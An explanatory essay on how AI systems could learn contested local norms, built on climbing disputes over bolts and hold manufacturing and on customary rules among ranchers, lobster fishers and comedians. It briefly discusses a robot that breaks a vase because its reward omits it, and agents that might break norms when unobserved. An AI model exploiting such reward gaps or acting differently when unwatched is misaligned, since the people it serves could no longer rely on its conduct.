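# How AI systems should learn and defer to contested local community norms

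## What are local community norms, and why are they hard for AI?

A local community norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that the members of a group share, expect of one another and enforce themselves. Most such norms are unwritten, many vary from place to place, and members often argue about them. AI systems encounter them when people ask what they may do somewhere, and increasingly when people send software to act there for them. Rock climbing is a well-documented case, because climbers have long disagreed about when it is acceptable to drill metal anchors into a cliff.

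Suppose a climber visiting an unfamiliar area is replacing the rusted bolts on an old route. A bolt is a metal anchor fixed permanently in a drilled hole, to which a climber clips the rope so that it can hold a fall. Between two of the old bolts is a long stretch with nothing to clip, and she asks an AI assistant whether she may add another bolt for safety. The cliff is on public land, and a volunteer-run local climbing organisation represents the area's climbers and works with whoever manages the land. The person who first climbed the route is still alive. The climbers who use the cliff disagree about whether routes like this one should get new bolts.

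That disagreement reflects two styles of climbing. In traditional climbing, the leader places removable gear in the rock on the way up, and the following climber takes it out. Sport climbing relies on bolts that are already there. The American Bar Association (2020) explains that traditional climbers prize a "clean" style that leaves little trace for the next party, though even their routes occasionally need a bolt, while sport climbers care more about athletic difficulty. Replacing a worn-out bolt is ordinary maintenance, and the American Alpine Club's *Anchor Replacement Fund* gives grants for it. Retro-bolting, which means adding bolts to a route that its first climbers climbed without them, is more contentious, and an objector may respond by chopping the new bolts (removing them or cutting them off). By tradition, the first ascensionist, the person who first climbed a route, is the authority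 on how much protection it gets.

### What makes something a norm

The visitor can't learn all of the local norms just by watching what people around her do. Everyone at the cliff may clip the existing bolts, for example, even though no one thinks a visitor may drill another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between two beliefs that sustain a norm. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people in the group follow the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and perhaps will punish anyone who doesn't. On her account, people follow a social norm because they hold both beliefs, and may stop following it if they lose either one.

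What people do can differ from what they approve of, and people can misjudge what others approve of. In one study that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Asking them only about their colleagues would have suggested a prejudice that none of them admitted to. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that nobody could make them share the catch. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, when that norm was the reason the hunters hid.

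Norms persist largely because members sanction people who break them. A sanction is any unpleasant consequence that members impose for breaking a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from correction and disapproving body language to gossip, ostracism and violence. Climbers might give an offender a cold silence in the car park, or remove a bolt the offender placed. Newcomers also learn from sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. On that view, just watching members sanction somebody else makes newcomers feel pressure to conform.

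Still, norms are more than sanctions. People often follow a norm when nobody could catch them breaking it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that some norms involve no sanctions at all. Sanctions can also be hard to recognise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation in game theory, a player punishes cheating by making the same move, so the moves alone do not show which was the offence. Similarly, someone who watches a climber chop a bolt off a cliff cannot tell from the act alone whether it is vandalism or enforcement, and other climbers may disagree about which it is.

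A land agency can change its rules by announcing the change, but nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose. Laws and norms overlap on public land. The agency may forbid drilling, and local climbers' approval would not make it legal, or it may allow drilling and leave the rest to the climbers. A preference belongs to one person. The visitor would like a safer route and the next climber may want a frightening one, but neither preference is a norm until people start to expect each other to follow it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also distinguishes norms from moral rules, which people follow from inner conviction whatever others do. The visitor may think that preventing a death is a moral question on which local custom has no bearing. If she still leaves the bolt out because the community's norm is against it, she is showing deference, which means following the norm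 even though her own judgement differs.

### Why instructions run out

The company that built the assistant could, in principle, have told it what to say about extra bolts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why this approach fails in general. They compare the goals that engineers give an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would fix the reward for every action in every circumstance, but economists have recognised for decades that nobody can write one. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some of what matters is impossible for a court to verify. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later. AI reward functions, which assign a score to each outcome, have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard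 misspecified goals as routine and largely unavoidable.

They take their main example from an earlier paper on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase of water appears in its path. The robot earns points for carrying boxes and loses none for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it. She understands from the norms and laws surrounding her job that the contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other people would think less of her, and she would feel ashamed.

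Adding a line about vases to the robot's instructions would not solve the problem. The boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. The right action depends on what the people concerned would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading a community's particular norms into a machine beforehand is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They think the machine needs to be able to consult those norms when something unexpected happens, as the worker can.

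But norms have gaps too. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 paper by Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that general rules leave ambiguities and conflicts in particular cases, which is why societies developed classification institutions, from councils of elders to courts, to decide which behaviour counts as acceptable. The visitor would soon encounter such a gap. Guidance from the Washington Climbers Coalition, for instance, rules out adding bolts to existing routes without "consultation or endorsement by the local climbing community and first ascensionist". Consultation and endorsement are very different, since a climber who writes to the first ascensionist, receives a firm no and drills anyway has still consulted. The sentence also doesn't settle what happens when the first ascensionist refuses and most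 of the locals are in favour.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a weak point in the comparison with human workers. The worker avoids the vase partly because she would be penalized for breaking it, and such external penalties are difficult to transfer to an AI system. In the bolt case, if the advice is bad, the locals shun the visitor and the assistant faces no penalty. They suggest building systems that treat predicted condemnation as a loss in itself, roughly as a conscience does. They describe their larger claim, that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on norms outside the system's own goals, as a conjecture.

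### Normative competence

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the worker's skill normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust one's own behaviour accordingly. An agent with this ability predicts how the community would classify an action and how likely members are to punish it, and considers both when choosing what to do.

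They also give a formal version. A classification *C* labels every action in every situation as permissible or impermissible, and a sanctioning scheme *σ* describes how members respond to violations. A newcomer knows neither, so it starts with beliefs about both and revises them as it gets feedback. It is "ε normatively competent" for a given range of possible communities if it falls short of an agent that knew the norms from the start by at most ε. Some rules come to light only when a newcomer violates them and members respond with a sanction. In such communities, ε has a minimum that no newcomer can get below, however capable it is. This matters for bolts because an assistant that learned about retro-bolting by trial and error would leave permanent holes in the cliff.

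An agent that is competent in this sense is not necessarily trustworthy, because it could still break norms when nobody is looking. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper therefore treats normative compliance as a separate property, and measures it by the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond the community's own stable pattern, including acts that go unpunished.

Most current training uses other methods. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train the model to apply them. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) objects that both methods treat values as something to extract and store, whereas norms emerge from how a group behaves and keep changing. She adds that a constitution makes little sense without institutions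 to settle what its open-ended terms mean.

The bolt case supports Hadfield up to a point. If a developer asked people who have never climbed to compare two answers, many would plausibly prefer the one that adds the bolt because it sounds safer, but their number wouldn't affect what the climbers at this cliff accept. The contrast is weaker than the talk suggests, though, because a written principle could tell a model to find out what the locals expect before it answers, and preference training could reward it for asking. Hadfield and her co-authors call the existing methods worth pursuing, but object that they leave the model without an up-to-date understanding of the particular community it is working in.

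Current models struggle with that reading. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small simulated communities with hidden, deliberately arbitrary rules. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 44.0 per cent of test episodes when it had to infer the rule, and in 90.7 per cent when it was told the rule. Each community had one fixed rule that applied to everybody, which made the task much easier than the visitor's at the cliff.

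### Whose norm, how old, and according to whom

The assistant has to work out whose norms apply. The local climbers, the first ascensionist, the organisation and the land agency all have some claim, and the visitor brings expectations from her home cliffs, where an extra bolt might be normal. Applying the norms of too broad a group can also do harm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes AI moderators that rigidly enforce a rule against slurs and so ban minority users who have reclaimed the words.

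Local norms also change, sometimes abruptly after long stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which went from ordinary to unacceptable. A model's training data end at some date, and may include guidebooks or forum threads that are decades older. An assistant could therefore identify the right group of climbers but report a norm they no longer hold.

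An assistant could also have the right group and current information, and still present one faction's view as the rule. A faction here is a part of the community that holds and promotes its own view of what the norm is or should be, and a contested norm is one whose content, scope or authority the members dispute. Definitions of a norm give different results in such cases. One definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, requires only that a significant proportion of the group hold the relevant attitude and that a significant proportion know this. If "significant" can mean less than half, two opposite rules about retro-bolting could both be norms at the same cliff. The theory behind the Knight First Amendment Institute paper instead requires a single shared classification for a stable order, so the divided climbers would have no settled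 norm on retro-bolting. An assistant that followed the first definition would tell the visitor about two norms, and one that followed the second would tell her that the question is open, but neither would be justified in simply answering yes.

### Describing, advising and acting

The stakes also depend on whether the AI is describing a norm or giving advice. An assistant that describes a norm reports what climbers at the cliff expect and where they disagree. It can get this wrong, but it doesn't have to accept the norm to report it accurately. If it advises a visitor, it might recommend leaving the route alone, or writing to the first ascensionist before drilling. To do so, it has to decide how far to defer to the norm and how to weigh it against the visitor's safety.

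An agent might order the hardware, send the local organisation a proposal in the visitor's name, or edit the route's entry in an online guide to show the new bolt. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper makes a related distinction between chatbots, which affect the world through what people come to believe, and agents, which carry out plans themselves with little supervision. If the assistant only talks, its mistake affects the rock only if the visitor acts on it, and she can still ask someone at the cliff first.

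Even a plain description of a norm can affect the norm, because norms rest on what people believe others do and approve of. If an assistant tells thousands of climbers that the locals accept added bolts, it may help make that true.

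## How do climbers make, enforce and dispute rules about bolts?

American climbers have fought over bolts since the late 1980s, when sport climbing spread from Europe. Until then, placing a bolt was usually hard work. In The Durango Herald's *Pikes Peak ‘bolt war’ pits iconic climbers against each other*, Stewart Green, a guidebook author who began climbing on Colorado's Pikes Peak in 1970, recalls needing about an hour to drill one inch into the granite by hand. Many sport climbers instead rappelled, lowering themselves on a rope from the top of the cliff, and drilled on the way down. This let them put a bolt wherever a leader might want one.

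Traditional climbers objected to how bolts were placed as well as to the bolts themselves. Some thought it was fine to remove the bolts from any route that could be climbed with only removable gear. In *The Self-Governance Challenges Facing Climbers, with Examples from Utah, Colorado, & Ontario*, Carter, Lam and colleagues describe climbers removing whatever protection they thought inappropriate, which sometimes led to physical fights, damaged property and closed cliffs. Climbers call these disputes the bolt wars. In Colorado they ended largely in a division of territory, according to The Durango Herald. Climbers bolted Rifle Mountain Park and Shelf Road heavily but left most routes in Rocky Mountain National Park and the Black Canyon of the Gunnison without bolts, so a bolt that would go unnoticed at Shelf Road could still start an argument in the Black Canyon.

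### The case for bolts and the case for leaving them out

A bolt makes a fall shorter and more predictable. A climber who falls from two metres above the last bolt drops about four metres, because the rope tightens only when the climber is two metres below it. The philosophers Ebert and Robertson, in *Adventure, climbing excellence and the practice of ‘bolting’*, contrast this with traditional climbing, where good placements may be far apart and each piece of gear holds only as well as the rock and the climber's skill allow.

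Supporters of extra bolts often argue from accidents. In 2022 a 22-year-old woman strayed off Snake Dike, a route in Yosemite, and took a long fall when she was far from her last protection. The American Alpine Institute's *Retro-Bolting Routes that are Dangerous* reports that one of the living climbers who made the first ascent favours adding bolts, and that the climber Peter Croft wants at least a few more so that people go the right way. New bolts might have helped the woman as much by marking the route as by catching her fall. Bolts also open cliffs to people who lack the skill, the nerve or the expensive gear for traditional climbing.

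Ebert and Robertson think the strongest argument for bolting is that it raises the standard of climbing, because elite climbers can attempt moves at the limit of their ability in relative safety. A traditional climber could reply that progress in sport climbing is worthless to anyone who doesn't value sport climbing. The argument therefore persuades traditional climbers only if skills learned in sport climbing transfer to traditional climbing. They seem to transfer on rock, since most of the best traditional climbers train on bolted routes. It is less clear that they transfer to winter climbing, because the hardest traditional winter routes require mental control that climbers may not learn from safe practice.

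Ebert and Robertson conclude that this argument justifies bolting only if the people who develop a sport cliff have good reason to expect benefits for traditional climbing and sincerely intend them. Many people bolt routes simply because they enjoy climbing them, and the argument doesn't justify those routes. Indoor walls also build strength, although Ebert and Robertson consider hard climbing on real rock the better training. Even if bolted routes are the best way to raise standards, there may be other reasons not to create them.

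Traditional climbers want to keep the uncertainty that bolts remove. Green says that lonely routes on Pikes Peak can feel like first ascents, because climbers have no line of bolts to follow and must find their own way. A purist could leave the bolts unclipped, but would still know that safety was within reach. Bolted cliffs are also hard to share. Ebert and Robertson quote a comparison with cricketers and footballers, who can share a ground by using it at different times of year. Traditional and sport climbers both want the cliff all year, and removing and replacing the bolts each season would be impractical. In Scotland, where cliffs are scarce, every new sport venue leaves less rock for traditional routes.

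The American Bar Association notes that sport climbing brings more bolts and denser crowds, which add to the effects on wildlife and on the look of a cliff. Ebert and Robertson find defensible arguments on both sides of the debate over bolts, but argue for a presumption in favour of traditional climbing in the Scottish mountains only.

Climbers don't always apply their own principles to particular routes. Evening Sends' *Snake Dike and a Return to Risk* describes respected climbers who agreed that a route should suit a leader who climbs at its grade. But they backed away from that principle when the example was the Bachar-Yerian, a famously frightening route in Yosemite, and none of them wanted to add bolts to it. An assistant that had learned only the principle would have wrongly predicted that they wanted more bolts.

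### How a fight over bolts can produce an organisation

Lisa Bogardus studied these arguments for *The Bolt Wars* (2012) through sixteen months as a participant observer in the climbing world and seventeen in-depth interviews. She focused on conflict among long-time traditional climbers over practices that reduce risk, so she describes a split within the traditional camp as well as one between traditional and sport climbers. Seventeen interviews can show how climbers argue for their version of the rules, but not how many climbers hold each version.

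Bogardus, quoted by Carter and colleagues, says that repeatedly removing and replacing bolts has damaged rock and led to violence and vandalism, but has also been "a powerful incentive for local climbers to address bolting issues collectively". On this account, the sanction did little to settle the rule directly, but the damage it caused led climbers to discuss the rule together.

David Carter's 2019 article on how climbers sanction one another links enforcement with signalling and deliberation. A public rebuke can punish the offender, show onlookers what the critic expects, and give them an occasion to argue about whether the rule is right. Carter and colleagues cite the article for the claim that norms can change through this process, particularly where climbers may lose access to a cliff and local leaders back the new norm. They cite Bogardus for the opposite case, where the consequences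 of disagreeing are less clear and disagreement tends to last. If they are right, climbers may settle on a rule partly to keep a threatened cliff open, and an observer could mistake this for a change in their views.

Closures also gave climbers a reason to organise nationally. The American Alpine Club set up an Access Committee in 1985 to deal with them, and in 1991 the committee became the Access Fund, an independent nonprofit that often bought threatened land. Local climbing organisations followed. Carter and colleagues counted at least 120 active in the United States, whose work ranges from repairing trails to lobbying land managers. Such groups seem less common in Europe, where governments and older mountain clubs do more of this work.

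A visitor or an AI system can ask a climbing organisation about local norms, but the organisation may not know the answer. When Carter and colleagues designed surveys with local organisations, some representatives worried that questions about bolting would revive tensions between vocal groups of climbers. An organisation with that worry has the least reason to ask its members about the norms they dispute most.

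### Tensleep Canyon

Tensleep Canyon lies on national forest land in Wyoming's Bighorn Mountains. Most of its routes are sport routes, so the climbers there had already accepted bolts, but they fought about the holds between the bolts. Nita Tallent, a plant ecologist who wrote a history of the dispute in 2023, discloses that her stepson helps lead the Tensleep Canyon Aerospace Society, one of the groups involved.

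In early summer 2018 Mike Ranta, a co-founder of that society, and his friends noticed a lot of glue on routes at a well-established cliff. Ranta remembers that they had "no judgement on that at the time". They changed their minds when they saw how many new routes had manufactured holds (holds created or enlarged by chipping, drilling or gluing the rock). Even these experienced locals did not at first recognise the glue as a sign of a violation.

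On 30 June 2018, Ranta and other climbers met a well-known route developer (someone who equips new routes) whom they suspected of manufacturing holds. They wanted to agree on how far a developer could alter a hold, and to stop anything beyond that. The manufacturing continued after the meeting, and Tallent found only contradictory recollections of what people said there.

Three of the canyon's original developers then posted an open letter on Facebook condemning the practice. Sage Magazine's *Ten Sleep*, a first-person account by a climber who spent that summer in the area, dates what appears to be the same document to 12 February 2019 and calls it a petition. Hundreds of climbers signed within hours. One of its authors told the writer that they also wanted the routes removed from the cliff and from guidebooks, so that chipping wouldn't come to seem normal. By this account, the developer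 who had been chipping routes agreed to stop but refused to remove the existing ones.

Some climbers reported the damage to the Forest Service, the federal agency that manages the land, and grew frustrated when it did not intervene. In July 2019 a group of them closed routes themselves at night. They removed bolts or cut them flush with the rock, and fixed bright red padlocks to the lowest bolts of some routes. They also filled holds with glue, so the punishment, like the original damage, altered the cliff with glue and tools.

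Access Fund's *What We Can Learn from the Ten Sleep Controversy* condemned both groups and noted that the Forest Service considered both sets of actions unlawful. On 19 July 2019 the district ranger, Traci Weaver, banned all new routes across the Bighorn National Forest until the agency had a climbing management plan. The ban relied on existing regulations against damaging natural features and building unauthorised trails. The raid had got the agency's attention, but the ban applied to every developer in the forest, including those who had never drilled a pocket.

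The Forest Service committed in 2005 to producing climbing plans within ten years. It collected 470 public comments on the Tensleep plan in early 2021, then stopped work because the ranger had left, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Tensleep Climbing Management Plan put on pause* (2021). It restarted the work in 2023. According to *Feds hit pause on Tensleep Canyon climbing plan again* (2025), it paused again because the ranger's post was vacant and several Native American tribes had asked for more consultation.

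A draft appeared in December 2025, and the public could comment until 20 January 2026. On 30 July 2026, seven years after the ban, the U.S. Forest Service's *Tensleep Canyon Climbing Management Plan* web page still listed the status as "Developing Proposal" and showed no decision date. The agency has meanwhile proposed its first national climbing policy, as Sheridan Media's *Forest Service Proposes First National Policy for Recreational Climbing on Public Lands* reports.

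### When does smoothing a hold become making one?

Hardly anyone at Tensleep defended manufacturing in public, but it was harder to say what counted as manufacturing. Developers commonly smooth or sand the canyon rock's sharp edges, which cut climbers' hands. Climbers call this comfortizing, and most accept it. The Access Fund's definition of manufacturing, which Tallent quotes, begins with "any conscious attempt to expand a hold" and also covers drilling pockets, gluing loose holds and attaching artificial ones to shape how the route climbs.

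Suppose a developer files the sharp lip of a two-finger pocket until it no longer cuts, which also makes the pocket a little bigger and easier to hold. Most climbers would call the work comfortizing if the developer only wanted to spare people's skin, but it would be manufacturing if the developer wanted an easier move. The difference is the developer's intent, which neither a ranger nor a camera could detect.

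Local climbers also objected to how much developers altered holds, even when the purpose was comfort. *Climbing management challenges on the Bighorn* (2020) quotes a description of the condemned tactics that includes "over-comforting climbing holds" and putting glue in pockets to make them feel less sharp. Nobody gives a measurement for how much is too much. The Bighorn Climbers' Coalition, the local climbing organisation, held three meetings with route developers about the public's concerns.

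Outsiders can miss the distinction. The American Bar Association's overview of climbing states that developing sport routes often includes some chipping or filing of holds. That may accurately describe what developers do, but an AI system that took it as a guide to what climbers approve of would give a visitor to Tensleep very bad advice.

The climbers' code has nevertheless become part of a proposed government rule. The coalition and the Access Fund wrote a best-practice document for developing routes, with help from the Forest Service. By 2023 the agency had confirmed that it would codify those practices. WyoFile's *Tensleep climbing plan could reopen route development in popular canyon* describes a proposal that would expressly prohibit manufacturing. The U.S. Forest Service's *Tensleep Canyon Climbing Management Plan Draft Environmental Assessment* (2025) directs readers to use it together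 with the coalition's document.

Under the draft, the Forest Service would review each proposed new route or area. It would prohibit gluing, artificial holds, and the use of "mechanical equipment to create holds where a natural hold did not exist". Developers also could not remove rock unless it endangered climbers. Enlarging a natural pocket with a drill does not obviously break the rule against creating holds, because a hold was already there, but it does break the rule against removing rock. Read strictly, that rule also forbids sanding a sharp edge, which most climbers accept. The draft's conditions do not mention comfortizing, so a developer would still depend on the coalition's document and on how agency staff read it.

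The draft also departs from the letter's requests. The Forest Service dropped an earlier plan to remove routes near those that climbers had already manufactured. The draft would ban new manufactured holds but leave the old ones in place.

Tribes and townspeople also have a claim on the canyon. The Forest Service invited thirteen tribes to consult, and several said they regard all of the canyon's rocks and cliffs as sacred. They consider drilling a hole for a bolt irreversible damage, so the difference between a sanded pocket and a drilled one hardly matters to them. Some said the canyon already has too many routes. The agency acknowledges that allowing existing climbing or new routes goes against those tribes' wishes, and calls its proposal an attempt at balance. Townspeople had little part in the early argument. Sage Magazine criticizes the climbing press for covering the dispute without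 mentioning the residents of Ten Sleep, the nearby town. An AI assistant that learned the climbers' code perfectly would still know the norms of only one group that cares about the canyon.

### Pikes Peak

Almost any local climber at Tensleep could have told a visitor that drilling new pockets was unacceptable. On Pikes Peak, above Colorado Springs, equally well-established locals would have given conflicting answers about bolts.

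In 2020 two respected climbers, Bosier Parsons and Brad Saren, warned Phil Wortmann, who had climbed on the peak since 1998, that they would take drastic action if he published a guidebook to it. They then began cutting bolts from his routes, and he suspected that they had stripped about a dozen. Parsons and Saren were longtime members and leaders of the local climbing organisation, the Pikes Peak Climbers Alliance, and Parsons had been its president.

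The two men appealed to a tradition they said was decades old. Saren told a reporter that climbers there did not bolt on rappel, did not place bolts where removable gear would work, and did not publish a guidebook. Wortmann thought he had followed most of these rules. He said he did not bolt routes that could be climbed without bolts, and had drilled all but one of his routes from the ground up. Parsons and Saren replied that he and others had admitted to bolting on rappel and had placed permanent gear beside usable cracks.

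Both sides therefore accepted something like the same rule, that bolts belong only where removable gear won't do. They disagreed about what had happened on particular routes and how much danger a climber should tolerate before drilling. Wortmann spaced his bolts so that a leader might take a big fall but would not die. Parsons thought that in some areas even new climbers should judge for themselves which risks to accept. An assistant could have reported the shared rule accurately without helping a visitor predict whether a given bolt would still be there at the end of the season.

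In August 2021 the alliance's board tried to settle the matter. It affirmed a survey in which 95 per cent of respondents approved of permanent anchors where temporary gear would be unsafe, said that it did not condone removing bolts, and voted to replace every anchor the two men had taken out. The survey is good evidence that few respondents wanted a peak with no permanent gear, but weaker evidence about Wortmann's bolts, because respondents approved anchors only where temporary gear would be unsafe, and the two sides disagreed about where that was. Saren also objected that the board had ignored bolting on rappel and the damage climbers do to alpine tundra on the way to the routes.

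The tradition seems to have become stricter during the dispute. In 2015 Parsons, as the alliance's president, signed a climbing plan for the nearby South Platte district that allowed infrequent permanent anchors where removable protection was unavailable. By 2021 Saren said that he and Parsons had adopted a "no-fixed-hardware ethic" on the peak in response to Wortmann. The two positions can be consistent, because they apply to different districts. But anyone who asked Saren about the old custom in 2021 would have heard a rule that the dispute had helped to shape.

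Parsons defended cutting the bolts as his right in a free country, and granted that Wortmann had the same right to place them. Ebert and Robertson reject a similar argument for bolting, because a personal project can be legal and morally decent and still interfere with other people's projects. On Pikes Peak, the argument permitted both placing the bolts and cutting them, so it did not settle whether they should be there.

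Green had respected the custom of silence for decades, and never wrote a guide to the peak although he wrote several to other places. But he opposed the chopping, and pointed out that placing a bolt scars the granite and removing it scars the rock again. A person can hold a norm and reject how others enforce it, so a count of people who condemn bolt-cutting would not show how many of them want the bolts.

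*Norm 3 We will not harm the experience of others*, from the UIAA, the international climbing and mountaineering federation, gives local communities precedence over how they treat their climbs. This doesn't resolve a dispute like this one, where everyone was local.

### Where a newcomer can look

Guidebooks, the obvious place to start, are written by people who take sides. The Aerospace Society's 2023 guide to Tensleep explicitly opposes manufacturing, and the society points out manufactured routes so that visitors can avoid or boycott them. The developer whom the letter criticised sells a rival guide of 1,110 routes, with the wall that drew the most criticism on its cover. A visitor who bought that guide could spend a week on those routes without learning that anyone objected. On Pikes Peak, having no guidebook was part of the tradition, so its absence was a clue to the norm.

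Online forums preserve arguments that guidebooks leave out. Parsons posted his defence, along with his earlier emails, on the climbing site Mountain Project. But forums contain only what people choose to post, and the climbers who met at Tensleep in June 2018 left no agreed record of what they said. Magazines can be just as incomplete. The dispute was already months old in autumn 2018 when, according to the *Sage Magazine* account, editors at all the major climbing magazines refused to publish anything about Tensleep because they feared that publicity would jeopardise access.

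Local organisations publish policies and answer emails, which makes them easier for an AI system to consult than a group of friends at the cliff. They also need to maintain good relations with land managers. After Tensleep, the Access Fund urged climbers to "speak with a unified voice" in favour of access, conservation and stewardship. That is sensible advice for a negotiation, but organisations that follow it may play down disagreements among climbers in their public statements.

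Written codes can also leave hard cases unresolved. Ebert and Robertson examine a 2004 code from the Mountaineering Council of Scotland, which discourages bolts on mountain cliffs but allows unspecified exceptions. It advises climbers to keep sea cliffs free of bolts in general, but also suggests that bolts may suit rock without natural protection. Some sea cliffs have no natural protection, and the code gives no way to choose between the two criteria, so climbers for and against bolting these cliffs can both cite it.

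Some evidence of what climbers have done is visible on the rock. WyoFile reports that Forest Service rangers surveyed Tensleep's cliffs and recorded where people had chipped or glued them. But skilled alterations are hard to spot. The developer at the centre of the dispute wrote in 2003 that many climbers use drilled holds without realising it, and another climber described a hold that snapped off in his hand and turned out to be epoxy coated in dust and chalk. A cliff without bolts may never have had any, or someone may have removed them recently.

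A visitor also can't tell from looking at bolts whether climbers discussed them before drilling. *To Bolt or Not to Bolt*, in Out There Outdoors, describes a climber near Spokane, Washington, who finds new bolts on a wall he has been developing. Nobody had spoken to him before placing them.

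## How do other communities govern themselves without formal law?

People also govern themselves by custom in work they depend on for income. Researchers have studied cattle ranchers in California, lobster fishers in Maine and American stand-up comedians closely enough to compare them with climbers. The comparison is useful because climbing could be a special case, since few climbers earn a living from it and the cliffs usually belong to someone else.

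Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, set out to test Ronald Coase's thought experiment about a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two neighbours would use the land in the same way whichever of them the law favoured. Ellickson studied Shasta County, in northern California, where the law on straying cattle differs from one area to the next. He carried out 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners. He sought out people who had owned cattle or had trouble with them, so the landowners he interviewed were probably older and more active in local affairs than most.

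The anthropologist James Acheson described Maine's lobster fishers in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). For *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (2008), Oliar and Sprigman asked nineteen working comedians what happens when one of them steals another's joke. They looked for a copyright lawsuit between rival comedians and found none.

### What the law would tell an outsider

Most of Shasta County is open range, where a cattle owner generally owes nothing when animals wander onto unfenced land and eat what is growing there. The county's elected board can close the range in a particular area, which makes owners there pay for the damage even if they were careful. But most of the cattlemen Ellickson met thought an owner should keep cattle off a neighbour's grass even in open range. One compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to somebody else's dinner.

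Asking the locals about the law wouldn't have helped much. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 correctly said which kind of range they lived in, but landowners generally believed that a cattle owner is never liable in open range. In fact, the owner is liable if the cattle break through a lawful fence (three strands of barbed wire can be enough) or if the owner deliberately drives them onto the land. A rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis drove his herds across his neighbours' land, and nobody interviewed thought he might be exceeding his legal rights.

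Judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters knew even less about some of this. They assumed that a livestock owner in closed range is liable only for carelessness, and they had little idea which areas were closed. One lawyer who raised livestock as a sideline was wrong about whether the land he lived on was closed range.

According to Acheson, Maine law let anyone with a state licence set lobster traps anywhere in state waters. In practice, a newcomer also needed to be accepted by a harbour's fishers, and could then fish only in that harbour's territory. A newcomer who relied on the licence alone would soon start losing traps.

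Copyright law would mislead a new comedian too. It protects the wording of a joke but not the idea, so a comedian may legally express a rival's premise in different words. Comedians regard that as stealing. One told Oliar and Sprigman that anybody can joke about having sex in a church, but that the idea of a priest catching the couple belongs to whoever thought of it. Copyright also makes two people who write a joke together its joint owners, but among comedians, whoever thought of the premise owns the joke, even if a friend supplied the punchline.

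### Who belongs, and where the rules are written

The lobster fishers have the clearest membership, because a harbour group either accepts someone or doesn't. People from established local families who start young find it easier to get in. Members learn the territory's boundary from landmarks such as a rock or a tree on the shore. The boundary is precise close to land and becomes vaguer further out.

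Shasta County's customs apply to rural neighbours generally, but the long-settled ranching families have the most practice with them. Old-timers might say that a family who arrived a generation ago hasn't been there very long. Many newcomers live on lots of five to forty acres, known as ranchettes, and are more likely than ranchers to call a county official about a stray cow. Nobody has written the customs down, and landowners gave Ellickson plenty of examples of neighbourly behaviour but never a general rule.

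Comedians are more scattered. The United States has perhaps 3,000 working comedians, and many will never meet, yet many of those interviewed called themselves a tribe. The people who book acts are often former comedians and help enforce the norm. Most of the audience doesn't share it. Some comedians said audiences don't care about originality at all, while others estimated that ten to twenty per cent of people do. A survey of people at a comedy club would therefore be a poor guide to what comedians expect of one another.

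Part of the comedians' norm is in print. The first of the ten commandments in *The Comedy Bible*, a manual for beginners, is not to covet a neighbour's "jokes, premises, or bits". Comedians who agree on that commandment still disagree about exceptions. Some think crediting the original comedian on stage makes borrowing less bad, and others think it makes no difference. Many also go easier on beginners who borrow while finding their own style.

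### How sanctions escalate

When a Shasta County rancher's cow gets out, someone usually telephones to say so. The caller means it as a favour, since the animal is valuable. A considerate owner fetches it promptly and apologises. If separating it from a herd is too much trouble, the two may agree to leave it where it is until the next round-up. The host then feeds it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and charges nothing. An outsider who noticed another rancher's brand on the cow might suspect theft.

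Neighbours keep a rough mental tally of such favours and of their other dealings, such as water and fence repairs. One man lost six or seven tons of hay to Ellis's cattle and put the loss at $300 to $500. Ellis offered him replacement hay, but he declined, partly because he thought he shouldn't have stacked the hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

Owners whose cattle repeatedly trespass face gossip first. If that fails, neighbours may herd the cattle to a place that is very inconvenient for the owner, or threaten to kill the animals. Killing a trespassing animal is a crime in California, but six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. He nevertheless ranks such retaliation as less serious than reporting a neighbour to the county, claiming money or suing. Even paying for damage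 could cause offence. Other cattlemen once rebuked a rancher for compensating a victim, because they thought it set a bad precedent. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock, so someone who read only the court files would think that cattle hardly ever strayed.

Lobster fishers also tend to begin with a warning. Acheson describes them tying two half hitches of rope around an intruder's buoy, or taking the lobsters and leaving the trap door open. If the intruder persists, they cut the line between the buoy and the trap, and the owner can no longer find or haul up the trap. Because cutting gear is illegal, they do it when nobody is watching.

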